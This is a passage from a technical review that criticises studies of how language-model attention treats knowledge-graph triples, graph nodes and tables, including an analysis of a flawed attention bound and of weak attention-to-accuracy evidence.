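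The order of the prompt partly explains how they changed. The examples come before the triples, so causal masking keeps their keys and values the same with and without triples. The query at the final position can change because it is computed from context that includes the triples, and the distance between that position and the examples can change too. The question comes after the triples, so its keys can also change.

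Distance alone can affect accuracy, at least over long stretches. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens between the evidence and the question and blocked all attention to those tokens. Accuracy of the Llama and Mistral models still dropped by at least 7.9 percent. Liu thinks the blocking itself caused the drop, because in the retrieval task the same neutral text lowered accuracy by up to 46 points when hidden and not at all when visible. Either way, the triples in Zhang and Zhang's prompts come to about 30 tokens, so distance is unlikely to be the main reason.

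### The compression bound

Zhang and Zhang offer a theorem on how much attention the examples can lose. It uses the average score of the triples' tokens, $\bar s_K$, the average score of the examples' tokens, $\bar s_D$, the number of tokens in the triples, $m$, and the number of tokens in the rest of the prompt, $T_0$:

$$A_D^{(K)}\;\ge\;A_D^{(0)}\cdot\frac{T_0}{T_0+m\,e^{\bar s_K-\bar s_D}}$$

The fraction on the right is the minimum share of their earlier attention that the examples should keep. The proof starts correctly, from the ratio $Z_0/(Z_0+Z_K)$ above. A lower bound on this ratio requires an upper bound on $Z_K$, which the proof takes from Jensen's inequality: $Z_K\le m\,e^{\bar s_K}$.

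Jensen's inequality gives the opposite bound, $Z_K\ge m\,e^{\bar s_K}$, which sets no upper limit on $Z_K$. The exponential function curves upward, so the average of the scores' exponentials is at least as large as the exponential of the average score. For example, two tokens with scores of 0 and 4 have an average score of 2, and $e^0+e^4$ is about 55.6, while $2e^2$ is only about 14.8.

The error matters in simple cases. If we add those two tokens to a prompt of ten example tokens that each have a score of 2, the bound implies that the examples keep at least 83 percent of their attention, but they keep 57 percent. The bound fails whenever a few tokens in a segment have much higher scores than the rest, a pattern that attention heads tend to produce.

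The same line contains a second slip. The proof also needs a lower limit on $Z_0$, the sum over everything except the triples, and Jensen's inequality does give one here. But that limit uses the average score of all the tokens in the sum, while the proof uses the average of the examples alone. If the examples score higher than the rest of the prompt, the proof's limit can fail.

A valid version would replace $\bar s_K$ with the highest score among the triples' tokens and $\bar s_D$ with the average over the whole earlier prompt, and it would be much weaker. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a sound result in the other direction. If at least $m$ other tokens score no more than $\Delta$ below the token the model needs, then the needed token's weight is at most $1/(1+m\,e^{-\Delta})$. This is a lower bound on dilution, whereas Zhang and Zhang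 wanted an upper bound. For measured attention neither bound is needed, because $1-A_K$ is exact as long as the scores are fixed.

Under the paper's own calibration, the measured attention violates the bound. For Mistral on CommonsenseQA, Zhang and Zhang take $m\approx30$, $T_0\approx350$ and a score difference of about 0.96. With these values the examples should keep at least 82 percent of their attention, but they kept 58 percent (13.3/22.8). The difference would have to be about 2.1 to lower the bound to 58 percent. The value 0.96 looks like the natural log of 2.6, the ratio between the attention per token of the triples and of the examples. Jensen's inequality doesn't explain the violation here, since fixed scores would have left the examples with about 90 percent, which is above the bound. The violation occurs because the scores changed, whereas the theorem assumes they stay fixed.

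### The content part and the format part

The paper's main theoretical idea is to split a token's score into two terms, one for content and one for format:

$$s_{ij}=s_{ij}^{\text{sem}}+b_j$$

Here $s_{ij}^{\text{sem}}$ depends on how well token $j$ matches the query at position $i$, and $b_j$ is a bonus for looking like part of a triple. This is reasonable as a way of thinking. Zhang and Zhang then also write the triples' attention share as the sum of a content share and a format share $\lambda\,\sigma(K)$, where $\sigma(K)$ rates how structured the text is and $\lambda$ is the model's sensitivity to structure.

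The second split doesn't follow from the first. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a bonus of $b$ multiplies a token's unnormalised weight by $e^b$ instead of adding a fixed amount to its share. The same bonus adds a lot to the share of a token that already matches the query and almost nothing to the share of one that doesn't. The authors concede that the decomposition is a heuristic that assumes the parts are additive.

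The paper estimates $\lambda\,\sigma(K)$ for Mistral at 0.05 to 0.07. Its bound adds this quantity to the attention score, which multiplies the attention weight by at most $e^{0.07}$, or 1.07. Format therefore raises attention by at most about 7 percent, and content accounts for the remaining 0.89 to 0.91 of the score difference. If the estimate were instead read as a share of attention, format would account for 5 to 7 of the triples' 10.3 percentage points, which is about half or more of their attention. The paper describes the exponential as amplifying a modest format bias, but it barely amplifies a bias as small as 0.07.

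#### The figures behind "two to three times"

The abstract supports its claim of two to three times the attention with two values of $\sigma$, 0.70 for triples and 0.25 for neutral text. But $\sigma$ doesn't measure attention. It adds a measure of repetition to the fraction of tokens that belong to a list of structural tokens, such as relation words and delimiters. The ratio of 2.8 therefore means only that, as expected, triples look more structured than neutral text, by a factor of 2.8 on this rating.

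Mistral gave the triples 2.6 times as much attention per token as the worked examples, but the examples also differ in content, are longer and are farther from the answer. A better comparison is between the irrelevant triples, at 7.7 percent, and neutral text, at about 3 percent, because neither is related to the question. In terms of odds, triple format would then multiply attention by about 2.7, and relevance (10.3 percent against 7.7) would multiply it by about 1.4. This is the paper's best evidence for a format effect, but it depends on the one number that isn't in a table.

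The abstract, however, speaks of "semantically equivalent" prose, and only the verbalised triples fit that description. These are the shares in the last layer, in percent:

| Model and dataset | Triples | Verbalised triples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 9.9 | 9.4 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 8.2 | 7.4 | 0.90 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 7.7 | 8.7 | 1.14 |
| LLaMA, CommonsenseQA | 6.4 | 5.0 | 0.79 |
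| LLaMA, HotpotQA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.71 |

If the triple format multiplied attention by 2.8, turning triples into sentences of the same length should reduce their attention to a little over a third of what it was. The sentences received between 0.71 and 1.14 times as much attention as the triples. Sentences are usually somewhat longer than triples, so attention per token may have dropped further than these ratios suggest. But the sentences would have to be two to three times as long as the triples to offset a 2.8-fold drop in attention per token, and a sentence like "a rug is often on a floor" is not that much longer than its triple.

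A diagram at the start of the paper shows the attention share of the same content rising from 25 to 48 percent when the content is rewritten from prose to triples. According to the caption, these values are illustrative. The measured shares for Mistral on CommonsenseQA are 9.4 percent for prose and 9.9 percent for triples.

Verbalising the triples also failed to restore the examples' share of attention. In Mistral, that share rose from 13.3 to 14.0 percent on CommonsenseQA, compared with 22.8 percent without any added facts, and fell by more than a point on the other two datasets. Adding facts therefore reduces the examples' share even when the facts are written as ordinary sentences.

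LLaMA's results do suggest a modest format effect, with reductions of 17 to 29 percent on all three datasets. That would fit with *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that the choice of delimiters and other structural markers in retrieved text can substantially affect results.

All of this assumes that the triples were in triple format, but in an appendix Zhang and Zhang describe the relevant triples as "rendered as natural language". Their error analysis includes triples like "bedroom closet IsA closet", with a relation label but no brackets or commas, which may be what they meant. The study tests triples against equivalent prose only if the model was given real triples, and in that case the effect is small. If the model was given sentences in both conditions, the table above compares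 two kinds of sentence.

#### Relevance in other layers

The claim that attention ignores relevance rests mainly on the last layer. The authors also measured three earlier layers, and report that the pattern holds there. Their figures for CommonsenseQA, in percent, are as follows (the values for the last layer differ slightly from those in the first table):

| Layer | Mistral, relevant | Mistral, irrelevant | LLaMA, relevant | LLaMA, irrelevant |
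|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| 31 (last) | 10.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Relevance makes almost no difference to attention shares in layer 0, because the vectors there hold only their own tokens and the final position has no information yet about what the question asked. By layer 20, relevant triples get nearly three times the share of irrelevant ones in LLaMA and nearly twice the share in Mistral. The difference narrows in the last layer but stays above a third. Format may well affect attention too, but the layer 20 results don't fit an account in which content hardly affects how much attention triples get.

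### Answers that triples fixed and answers they broke

Adding triples changed some answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. In Mistral on CommonsenseQA, relevant triples fixed 14 answers out of 200 and broke 18. Zhang and Zhang compared attention in the two groups:

| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | Answers broken | Answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Triples' share | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Examples' share without triples | 22.8 | 23.5 |
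| Examples' share with triples | 13.3 | 13.4 |

The attention shares were nearly the same even though the outcomes were opposite, so no one could have told from the shares alone which answers the triples had helped.

The error examples show that the effect of each triple depended on its content. For the question "Where are traveling clothes often kept?" the correct option was luggage, but the triple "bedroom closet IsA closet" pointed the model to a different place. For "Are both Lygodium and Maxillaria orchids?" the triple "lygodium IsA fern genus" gave the model the fact it lacked.

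The authors take the similar attention in the two groups as support for their theory that format determines how much attention the triples get and content determines whether that attention helps. But we would expect the same result if attention in the last layer had no bearing on the answer. Both groups consist of answers that changed when triples were added, so the model relied on the triples in both, whether they helped or hurt. Comparing two groups with similar reliance can't show whether attention tracks reliance.

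Testing whether attention indicates reliance also requires the other 168 questions, whose answers stayed right or stayed wrong. If the triples received 10 percent of the attention when they changed the outcome and 3 percent when they didn't, attention would be a decent guide to reliance. The comparison with verbalised triples reports an average share of 9.9 percent for the relevant triples on this dataset. If that average covers all 200 questions, the share on the 168 must also be about 9.9 percent, and attention to the triples doesn't distinguish the questions where they mattered from those where they didn't. But the average may cover only the 32 questions whose outcome changed, which would leave the question open.

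Attention can predict better when the experimenter knows which words hold the correct answer and picks the heads that attend to them. Liu took the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in a short prompt and measured their attention to it in longer ones. Across about 126,000 trials, that attention explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how far the correct answer's probability fell, depending on the model, while prompt length explained at most 8 percent. Among prompts without a contradicting statement, where the probability fell little, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent. Liu didn't alter the attention, and describes the evidence as predictive, not causal.

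### Accuracy

If format diverts attention from the examples and this hurts performance, irrelevant triples should lower accuracy, because they take attention without adding useful information. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For irrelevant triples, the CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA figures combine results that the paper lists separately by difficulty.

| Model and dataset | Nothing added | Relevant triples | Irrelevant triples | Neutral text | Verbalised triples |
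|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 70.0 | 68.0 | 72.5 | 71.5 | 70.0 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 22.0 | 24.5 | 23.0 | 21.0 | 26.0 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| LLaMA, CommonsenseQA | 73.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| LLaMA, HotpotQA | 24.5 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 74.5 | 70.0 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 71.5 |

Irrelevant triples raised accuracy in three rows, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one. On the CommonsenseQA questions in the attention analysis, they cut the examples' attention share in Mistral from 22.8 to 14.0 percent. Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by 2.5 points, which is probably noise, but there is no sign that the smaller attention share hurt accuracy.

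The examples may have contributed little to accuracy. When Zhang and Zhang varied the number of examples while keeping the relevant triples in the prompt, Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 68.5 percent with one example and 68.0 percent with seven. If six additional examples didn't improve accuracy, paying somewhat less attention to three is unlikely to reduce it much.

With 200 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 6.5 points in either direction. None of the differences in the table exceed that. For the comparison between relevant triples and nothing, the authors extended the test to 1,000 questions and used McNemar's test, which looks only at the answers that changed and asks whether fixes and breaks are further apart than chance would explain:

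| Model and dataset | Fixed | Broken | Net change (points) | p-value, corrected for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 40 | 61 | −2.1 | 0.276 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 28 | 21 | +0.7 | 1.00 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 26 | 39 | −1.3 | 0.816 |
| LLaMA, CommonsenseQA | 38 | 61 | −2.3 | 0.159 |
| LLaMA, HotpotQA | 37 | 11 | +2.6 | 0.001 |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 17 | 35 | −1.8 | 0.105 |

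Only one result remains significant after the correction, and it is a gain. But the correction is strict, and two models lost just over two points on CommonsenseQA, so a small harm there is fairly believable. These results are fragile, though, because LLaMA's loss on TriviaQA was significant after correction (0.042) with about 500 questions but not with 1,000.

The baselines also vary between samples. In the table, Mistral scores 22.0 percent on HotpotQA without triples, and relevant triples appear to add 2.5 points. On a separate sample of HotpotQA questions, it scored 28.0 percent without triples, and using that baseline would turn the gain into a loss of 3.5 points. The direction also reversed when Mistral was stored at 16 bits per weight instead of 4, with 32 percent correct without triples and 28 percent with them. That test had only 50 questions, though, so the difference is two answers.

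If relevant triples really do some harm on CommonsenseQA, the way the dataset was built offers a more direct explanation than attention to the examples. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built *CommonsenseQA* from ConceptNet, the same knowledge graph that supplied the triples. They picked a concept and three others that shared the same relation to it. For example, "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" are all found at a "river". For each of the three, crowd workers wrote a question that it answered and the other two didn't. Each question also had two more wrong options, one taken from ConceptNet with the same relation and one made up by the workers.

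Three of the four wrong options are connected to the question's main concept in the same way as the right one. A search for ConceptNet triples similar to a question about a river can therefore return a true statement about a bridge when the answer is a waterfall. This may be why the relevant triples lowered accuracy, since they can name plausible wrong answers and irrelevant triples don't.

Liu found a similar contrast with format held constant. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, statements with the same wording as the evidence but about other things lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by only 0.02 to 0.34 on average. When at least one of the statements gave a different code for the thing in question, the drop was 1.38 to 3.24. Liu's statements were sentences, not triples, and the contradictions were more blatant than anything in ConceptNet.

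The largest effect in Zhang and Zhang's study also comes from content. Replacing the ConceptNet triples with a Wikipedia passage raised Mistral's score on HotpotQA from 24.5 to 61.5 percent and LLaMA's from 26.5 to 58.0. HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia, so the passages were likely to contain the needed facts, while ConceptNet mostly contains commonsense facts about everyday things. The passages also differ from the triples in length and coherence, so the result doesn't show that prose is a better format. It does suggest that people who build question-answering systems should give the source of the facts much higher priority than their formatting.

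### The proposed remedies

Zhang and Zhang suggested five ways to reduce the attention that triples attract and tested two of them. One was to verbalise the triples, which means rewriting them as sentences. They count this as a success because it lowered the triples' attention share in LLaMA and because accuracy was at least as high as with nothing added in four of six cases, although two of those four were ties. The more relevant test of format is the comparison with ordinary triples. Verbalising raised accuracy in four cases, lowered it in one and made no difference in one. The largest gain was 2 points, so this is weak evidence of a benefit, but rewriting triples as accurate sentences doesn't seem to hurt.

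The other remedy they tested was putting phrases such as "Consider that" or "Furthermore" before each triple to break up the block. In LLaMA, this lowered the triples' attention share by 20 to 39 percent, and accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.5 points across all three datasets. In Mistral, the share rose by 15 to 59 percent, while accuracy fell on two datasets, including by 6.5 points on TriviaQA, and rose by one point on HotpotQA. They think the added phrases attracted attention of their own in Mistral. If they counted the phrases as part of the triples, the longer segment could also have raised the share. Accuracy mostly fell whether attention to the triples rose or fell.

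Three of the remedies are untested. One adds an instruction that the facts "are for reference only". Another trains the model with a penalty for attending to irrelevant triples. The third subtracts a constant $c$ from the scores of the triples' tokens before softmax, which multiplies their unnormalised weights by $e^{-c}$. With $c=1$, the triples' share in Mistral's last layer would fall from 10.3 percent to about 4 percent if nothing else changed.

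Subtracting a constant would also have tested reliance, because it reduces attention to the triples and leaves the text in place. Zhang and Zhang ran no such test, and list blocking attention and swapping internal values between runs as future work. Blocking attention to the triples in the last layer alone would not be enough. The averaged figures imply that removing the triples entirely from that layer's softmax would raise the examples' share only from 13.3 to 14.8 percent (13.3/0.897), far below the 22.8 percent they had before. Most of their loss comes from changed scores, which probably originate in earlier layers, so an experimenter would have to block the triples there as well.

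## Attention inside graphs and tables written out as text

Zhang and Zhang compared triples with other kinds of text, while several other studies measure which triples, nodes or cells get the attention within a single structured input. These researchers often know which part of the input holds the answer. If attention reflects what the model uses, the model should attend more to that part when it answers correctly than when it answers wrongly.

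### Attention to the triples that hold the answer

Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, looked for signs in a model's attention that its answer was wrong. They gave Llama-2-7B 5,000 questions from MetaQA, a dataset about films. Each question needs one link in a knowledge graph, such as that between a film and its director. The prompt contained 20 triples, including all those on the shortest path from the entity in the question to the correct answers, which here are the triples that state the answer. Neighboring triples made up the rest.

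Their measure, Path Reliance Degree (PRD), is the attention share of the path's tokens minus the share of all other tokens. It averages over every layer, every head and every token of the answer. With $P$ for the path's tokens, $\bar P$ for all others and $Y$ for the answer's positions, it is

$$\text{PRD}=\frac{1}{LH|Y|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i\in Y}\left(A_P^{(l,h)}(i)-A_{\bar P}^{(l,h)}(i)\right)=2\bar A_P-1$$

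The last step holds because the two shares sum to one. PRD is therefore the path's average attention share, $\bar A_P$, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Li and colleagues expected a high PRD to be a bad sign, because a model that concentrates on one path might not use other evidence. That concern makes more sense for questions that need several facts than for the questions in this study, where the path is the evidence. Wrong answers did have a higher PRD, but only by 0.18 standard deviations. Taken at face value, this means the model gave slightly more attention to the triples with the answer when it got the answer wrong. The study only compares attention with accuracy, without removing triples or changing the attention.

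The number of correct answers each question has could explain the difference. A question about a prolific director's films has many correct answers, and each adds a triple to the path, which tends to raise PRD. The scoring also makes such questions easier to fail. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference exactly or had a word-overlap score (F1) of at least 0.3. A model that names one film out of six scores about 0.29, if the titles are equally long, and fails. "Frank Lloyd Wright" would pass as the architect of Gehry Tower with a score of 0.4, because it shares the word "Frank" with the correct name, Frank Gehry. Comparing questions with the same number of correct answers would control for that number, but some wrong answers would still pass.

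#### The four groups

Li and colleagues also computed a semantic alignment score. It compares the model's internal vector for each answer token with its vectors for the triples on and around the path, and keeps the highest similarity. They split the answers at the median of both scores and reported the percentage of wrong answers in each group:

| | Low alignment | High alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Low PRD | 22.2 | 5.0 |
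| High PRD | 10.9 | 9.5 |

The paper's main claim, that strong reliance on the path is associated with hallucination, holds only for answers with high alignment. Among answers with low alignment, those with less attention to the path were wrong twice as often. If the groups were equally large, 13.6 percent of the low-PRD answers would be wrong, compared with 10.2 percent of the high-PRD answers. The two scores have a correlation of −0.26, so the groups probably differ in size, but adjusting for this still gives error rates of about 12 percent for low PRD and 10 percent for high PRD.

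Both results could be true, because a few wrong answers with a very high PRD could raise the average without affecting a split at the median. Still, the direction of the effect seems to depend on the analysis. The error rates don't match either. The reported test statistics and effect sizes imply that about 7 percent of the 5,000 answers were wrong, while the four groups imply about 11 percent.

#### An implausible median

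The median PRD was 0.727, which means that the path got 86 percent of the attention. This is hard to believe. According to the paper's appendix, the path typically takes up two to four of the 20 triples. Even if the instructions and the question got no attention, each path token would need roughly 25 to 57 times as much attention as each token in the other triples. In Zhang and Zhang's figures for Mistral, all the triples together got about 10 percent of the attention in the last layer. "All other tokens" may mean only the other triples, but a PRD of 0.727 would still require the path to get at least 73 percent of the attention.

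PRD also varies less than one would expect if some paths have twice as many triples as others. It averaged about 0.75 in the upper half of the answers and 0.70 in the lower half, a difference of two or three percentage points in attention share.

The code may have counted the wrong tokens. If it searched the prompt for the names on the path, it would also have found them in neighboring triples, which share entities with the path. Llama-2's tokenizer normally adds a start marker to any text it encodes, so a search for encoded names could also have matched the marker at the top of the prompt, which is typically an attention sink. PRD would then mostly measure attention to that marker. This is a guess, but an error seems more likely than a true share of 86 percent. Until someone recomputes the measure, the small difference between right and wrong answers is weak evidence for or against reliance.

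#### The detector

Li and colleagues then trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They report its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Information used | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PRD | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Alignment score | 0.63 | 0.63 |
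| Both | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Both and surface cues | 0.83 | 0.85 |

PRD alone is barely better than guessing. This agrees with the small effect size, since two bell curves of equal width whose means differ by 0.18 standard deviations give an AUC of 0.55.

Most of the full detector's gain comes from surface cues such as the answer's length, repetitions and commas. The paper doesn't report a detector that uses only these cues, so they might do nearly as well without any internal measurements. On Llama-2, PRD and the alignment score together do worse than the paper's best simpler method, which compares embeddings of the question and the answer and reaches 0.69. The cues may also predict how an answer was graded better than they predict whether it contains invented facts, because the detector's labels came from exact matching, and a long list with many commas is unlikely to match exactly.

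Researchers can compute PRD for a new question only if they already know the correct answer, because the path leads to that answer.

### Distance between linked facts

Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, found the opposite pattern in a selected set of attention heads, where models gave the needed facts less priority when they answered wrongly. They attribute this to distance in the prompt. Writing out a graph means putting its nodes in an order, which forces some linked nodes far apart.

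Graph bandwidth measures how much separation between linked nodes is unavoidable when a graph is written out as a sequence. It is the longest gap between two linked nodes, counted in places, under the ordering that makes this gap shortest. A chain has a bandwidth of 1, while a star with one center and 19 other nodes has a bandwidth of 10, because at least ten of those nodes must be on the same side of the center.

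A triple keeps both ends of a link together, but related triples can still be far apart in the text. Answering a question about the birthplace of Gehry Tower's architect requires both (Gehry Tower, architect, Frank Gehry) and (Frank Gehry, place of birth, Toronto), and there may be 30 other triples between them.

Distance can lower attention because of rotary position embedding, the method many current models use to represent word order. It divides each query and key into $N$ pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $m$ rotates at speed $\theta_m=b^{-m/N}$, where $b$ is a constant of the model. If $\rho_m$ is how well the query and key match in pair $m$ before rotation, the fraction of the expected score that remains at a distance of $\delta$ tokens is roughly

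$$r(\delta)=\frac{\sum_m\rho_m\cos(\delta\theta_m)}{\sum_m\rho_m}\approx 1-\frac{\ln\delta+0.577}{\ln b}$$

With $b=10{,}000$, about 51 percent of the score remains at 50 tokens and 26 percent at 500. If each node takes 50 tokens, a 20-node star can't avoid a gap of 500 tokens. Qwen2.5, the model family in most of the paper's experiments, uses $b=1{,}000{,}000$, which would leave 51 percent at 500 tokens.

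The approximation makes the strong assumption that all pairs contribute equally to the match. Training can shift the match to pairs that rotate slowly, for which $\delta\theta_m$ stays close to zero and distance barely weakens the match. Loveland and colleagues checked the formula by simulation, but they generated the queries and keys according to the theory. The simulation therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't measure how much distance weakens the match in real heads.

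Their test on a real model used parts of citation graphs. They replaced each paper's text with its subject label, listed every paper's label and neighbors in the prompt, and asked Qwen2.5-3B for the most common label among one paper's neighbors. They measured attention from the last token of the prompt in layer 29, about 80 percent of the way through the model, using the quarter of heads with the highest scores before rotation. For each neighbor, they counted how many prompt tokens scored higher than the neighbor's own tokens.

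At similar distances, more tokens outranked the neighbors when the answer was wrong. The neighbors' ranks also worsened with distance, and worsened faster for wrong answers. This is better evidence than Li and colleagues' that attention is related to accuracy, because the measure focuses on heads that plausibly carry the information. However, the size of the graph could affect both the ranks and the accuracy. A longer prompt has more tokens that can outrank a neighbor, and a paper with more neighbors requires more counting. Comparing answers at similar distances controls for only part of this.

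Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B or switching to the 7B version improved the ranks, especially for questions whose answers went from wrong to right. The paper takes this as a sign that both methods work partly by correcting attention. But the questions answered wrong at first also started with worse ranks, so they had more room to improve.

### Attention and the graph's links

If linked nodes attended to each other more than unlinked ones, attention would at least reflect the graph. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*. They turn each node's description into a single vector that takes the place of one token, so their input isn't quite text. A prompt contains a central node, eight neighbors and eight neighbors of each of those, and the model must classify the central node.

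Guan and colleagues consider attention ideal if it is highest for the central node and falls with each step away from it. Attention between nodes instead depended mostly on position in the prompt and rose sharply for the last few nodes. That rise may come partly from averaging, since no later node exists to attend to the last one. If the average leaves out masked pairs, the last node's figure is its attention to itself. Attention from ordinary words to nodes came closer to the ideal, with peaks at the direct neighbors.

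A model can use the links without matching this ideal, so the more important experiment changed the links and measured accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications. In the Roman-Empire dataset, the nodes are words from a Wikipedia article and many of the links are grammatical. The other datasets link articles, medical papers or products.

| Dataset | Original graph | Outer nodes regrouped | All neighbors shuffled | Unrelated nodes swapped in |
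|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | 78.6 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| PubMed | 83.7 | 83.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 44.9 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.1 |
| Roman-Empire | 80.9 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 57.8 |

Guan and colleagues conclude that the model makes little use of the links. This holds for links between the outer nodes and the direct neighbors, at least on WikiCS and PubMed. Regrouping alone lowered accuracy on Amazon-Ratings, but not with Vicuna or Llama 3. However, shuffling the direct and outer neighbors lowered accuracy on all four datasets, by 18 points on Roman-Empire, so the model clearly relies on which nodes appear as direct neighbors.

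An appendix reports attention under the same changes. On Roman-Empire, average attention from the eight neighbors to the central node ranged from 0.023 for the first to 0.004 for the last. Swapping the neighbors for unrelated nodes left all eight averages unchanged to three decimal places, even though accuracy fell by 23 points. The averages alone would not reveal that the neighbors had become useless.

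The attention figures come from smaller samples with one center and eight neighbors, so they aren't exactly comparable to the accuracy test. The information may also reach the answer by another route, such as attention from the question's words to the neighbors. Even so, changing the input changed the output a great deal without changing the measured attention.

### Changing which nodes attend to each other

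Guan and colleagues also changed attention directly by retraining the model with a mask that let each node attend only to nodes within a certain number of links. Limiting attention to direct neighbors raised accuracy from 80.7 to 83.1 percent on Roman-Empire and by less than a point on WikiCS and Amazon-Ratings, but lowered it from 82.9 to 80.5 percent on PubMed. Attention between nodes therefore affects the answer, though usually not by much.

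The paper recommends training with a narrow window and then letting all nodes attend to each other when the model is in use. On WikiCS, this does better than ordinary training with a window of three links (77.8 percent against 77.5) but worse with a window of two (75.0). The paper also defines a setting in which nodes attend only to themselves. Results for that setting would have shown whether nodes need to attend to each other at all, but the paper reports none.

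Loveland and colleagues made their change without retraining. Their method, GaLA, adds a bonus to the attention score between tokens of different nodes, in the first half of the layers:

$$\tilde s_{ij}=s_{ij}+\frac{\lambda_h}{d(i,j)}$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the number of links between the two tokens' nodes, and $\lambda_h$ sets the strength for each head. On the label-counting task with the Cora citation graph, accuracy rose from 83.3 to 90.4 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and from 69.3 to 87.9 percent for Ministral-3B. With real paper texts in place of labels, Qwen2.5-3B gained 5 points on PubMed and less than 2 on the other two graphs. Ministral-3B gained half a point on Cora and lost accuracy on the other two.

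The gains on the counting task are large enough to show that attention between nodes matters there, but not that the graph's links made the difference. All nodes in a prompt lie within two links of the target, so any two are at most four links apart and get at least a quarter of the full bonus. GaLA therefore raises attention between nodes in general and lowers attention to everything else in the prompt. Giving the bonus to randomly chosen heads still brought Qwen2.5-3B to 87.8 percent on Cora. Running GaLA with the distances of a shuffled graph would separate the effect of the links from that of a general boost.

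GaLA also doesn't validate the rank measure. The ranks describe attention from the last token in a late layer, while the bonus applies between nodes in early layers. Loveland and colleagues don't report whether the ranks improved when GaLA corrected an answer.

### The same table in several formats

Tables raise a similar problem, because writing a table out row by row can put two cells from the same column far apart. In *TABQAWORLD*, Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared table formats on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both text and images. It answered 81.8 percent of questions about Wikipedia tables correctly when given the table as an image, and between 70.7 and 72.2 percent when given it in each of three text formats.

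For the text formats, they also measured attention from the position that generates the answer and averaged it over all 36 layers. JSON repeats the column names in every row, while LaTeX and Markdown give them once at the top.

| | JSON | LaTeX | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (percent) | 72.2 | 70.7 | 71.2 |
| Header-to-data attention ratio | 1.29 | 1.95 | 2.10 |
| Same, for right and wrong answers | 1.3 and 1.2 | 2.0 and 1.7 | 2.3 and 1.6 |
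| Attention to the table (percent) | 51.6 | 36.3 | 36.7 |
| Same, for right and wrong answers | 51 and 52 | 34 and 43 | 34 and 43 |
| Entropy | 4.71 | 5.13 | 5.14 |
| Same, for right and wrong answers | 4.6 and 4.9 | 5.1 and 5.2 | 5.1 and 5.1 |

The header-to-data ratio divides attention per token in the column names by attention per token in the cells. Kwok and colleagues describe the attention to the table as the table's share of the prompt's attention, but their formula divides attention per table token by attention per token in the whole prompt. By that formula, 51.6 percent means that a table token gets about half as much attention as the average prompt token.

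Entropy measures how widely attention spreads over the table's content. If the figures use natural logarithms, 4.71 is equivalent to an even spread over 111 tokens, and 5.14 to one over 171. Roughly 30 to 50 percent of this gap comes from the number of tokens available. By the paper's counts, JSON has about 238 content tokens, LaTeX 269 and Markdown 296, so even spreads would give JSON a lower entropy than the other two.

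The model is hardly more accurate with JSON than with the other two formats, so there is little advantage to explain. The percentages fit 143, 140 and 141 correct answers out of 198, a difference of three questions at most. Kwok and colleagues nevertheless argue that repeating the column names helps the model understand each row, and that JSON's attention figures explain its slightly higher accuracy.

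The comparison of right and wrong answers mostly contradicts this explanation. In both LaTeX and Markdown, wrong answers had more attention on the table than correct ones (43 percent against 34), the opposite of what we would expect if that attention helped. Correct answers also had the higher header-to-data ratio in all three formats, although the explanation treats JSON's low ratio as an advantage. Only entropy fits, and in Markdown it shows no difference between right and wrong answers. Harder questions or longer tables may explain some of these patterns. The study can't rule this out because it compared attention with accuracy and didn't change attention directly.

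The attention evidence for images comes from one table of industrial plants and 20 questions about it, such as how many plants are in Algeria. The researchers marked the cells a person would need to answer each question and measured how far the model's attention per cell departed from those marks. The model's attention was closer to the marks when it was given the table as an image than when it was given any of the text versions. This fits the higher accuracy with images, but the much stronger GPT-5.4 did not share that accuracy advantage. It answered 87.4 percent of the Wikipedia questions correctly with JSON and 85.9 percent with images.

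It is also unclear whether Qwen3-VL-8B relied on the image alone. The study's standard prompt for each reasoning step includes the first 15 rows of the table as JSON, apparently for every format tested. If the image prompts also contained these rows, the model had two copies of much of the table, and removing the JSON rows would be a simple way to test how much it relied on them.

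## The dispute over attention as explanation, 2019 to 2022

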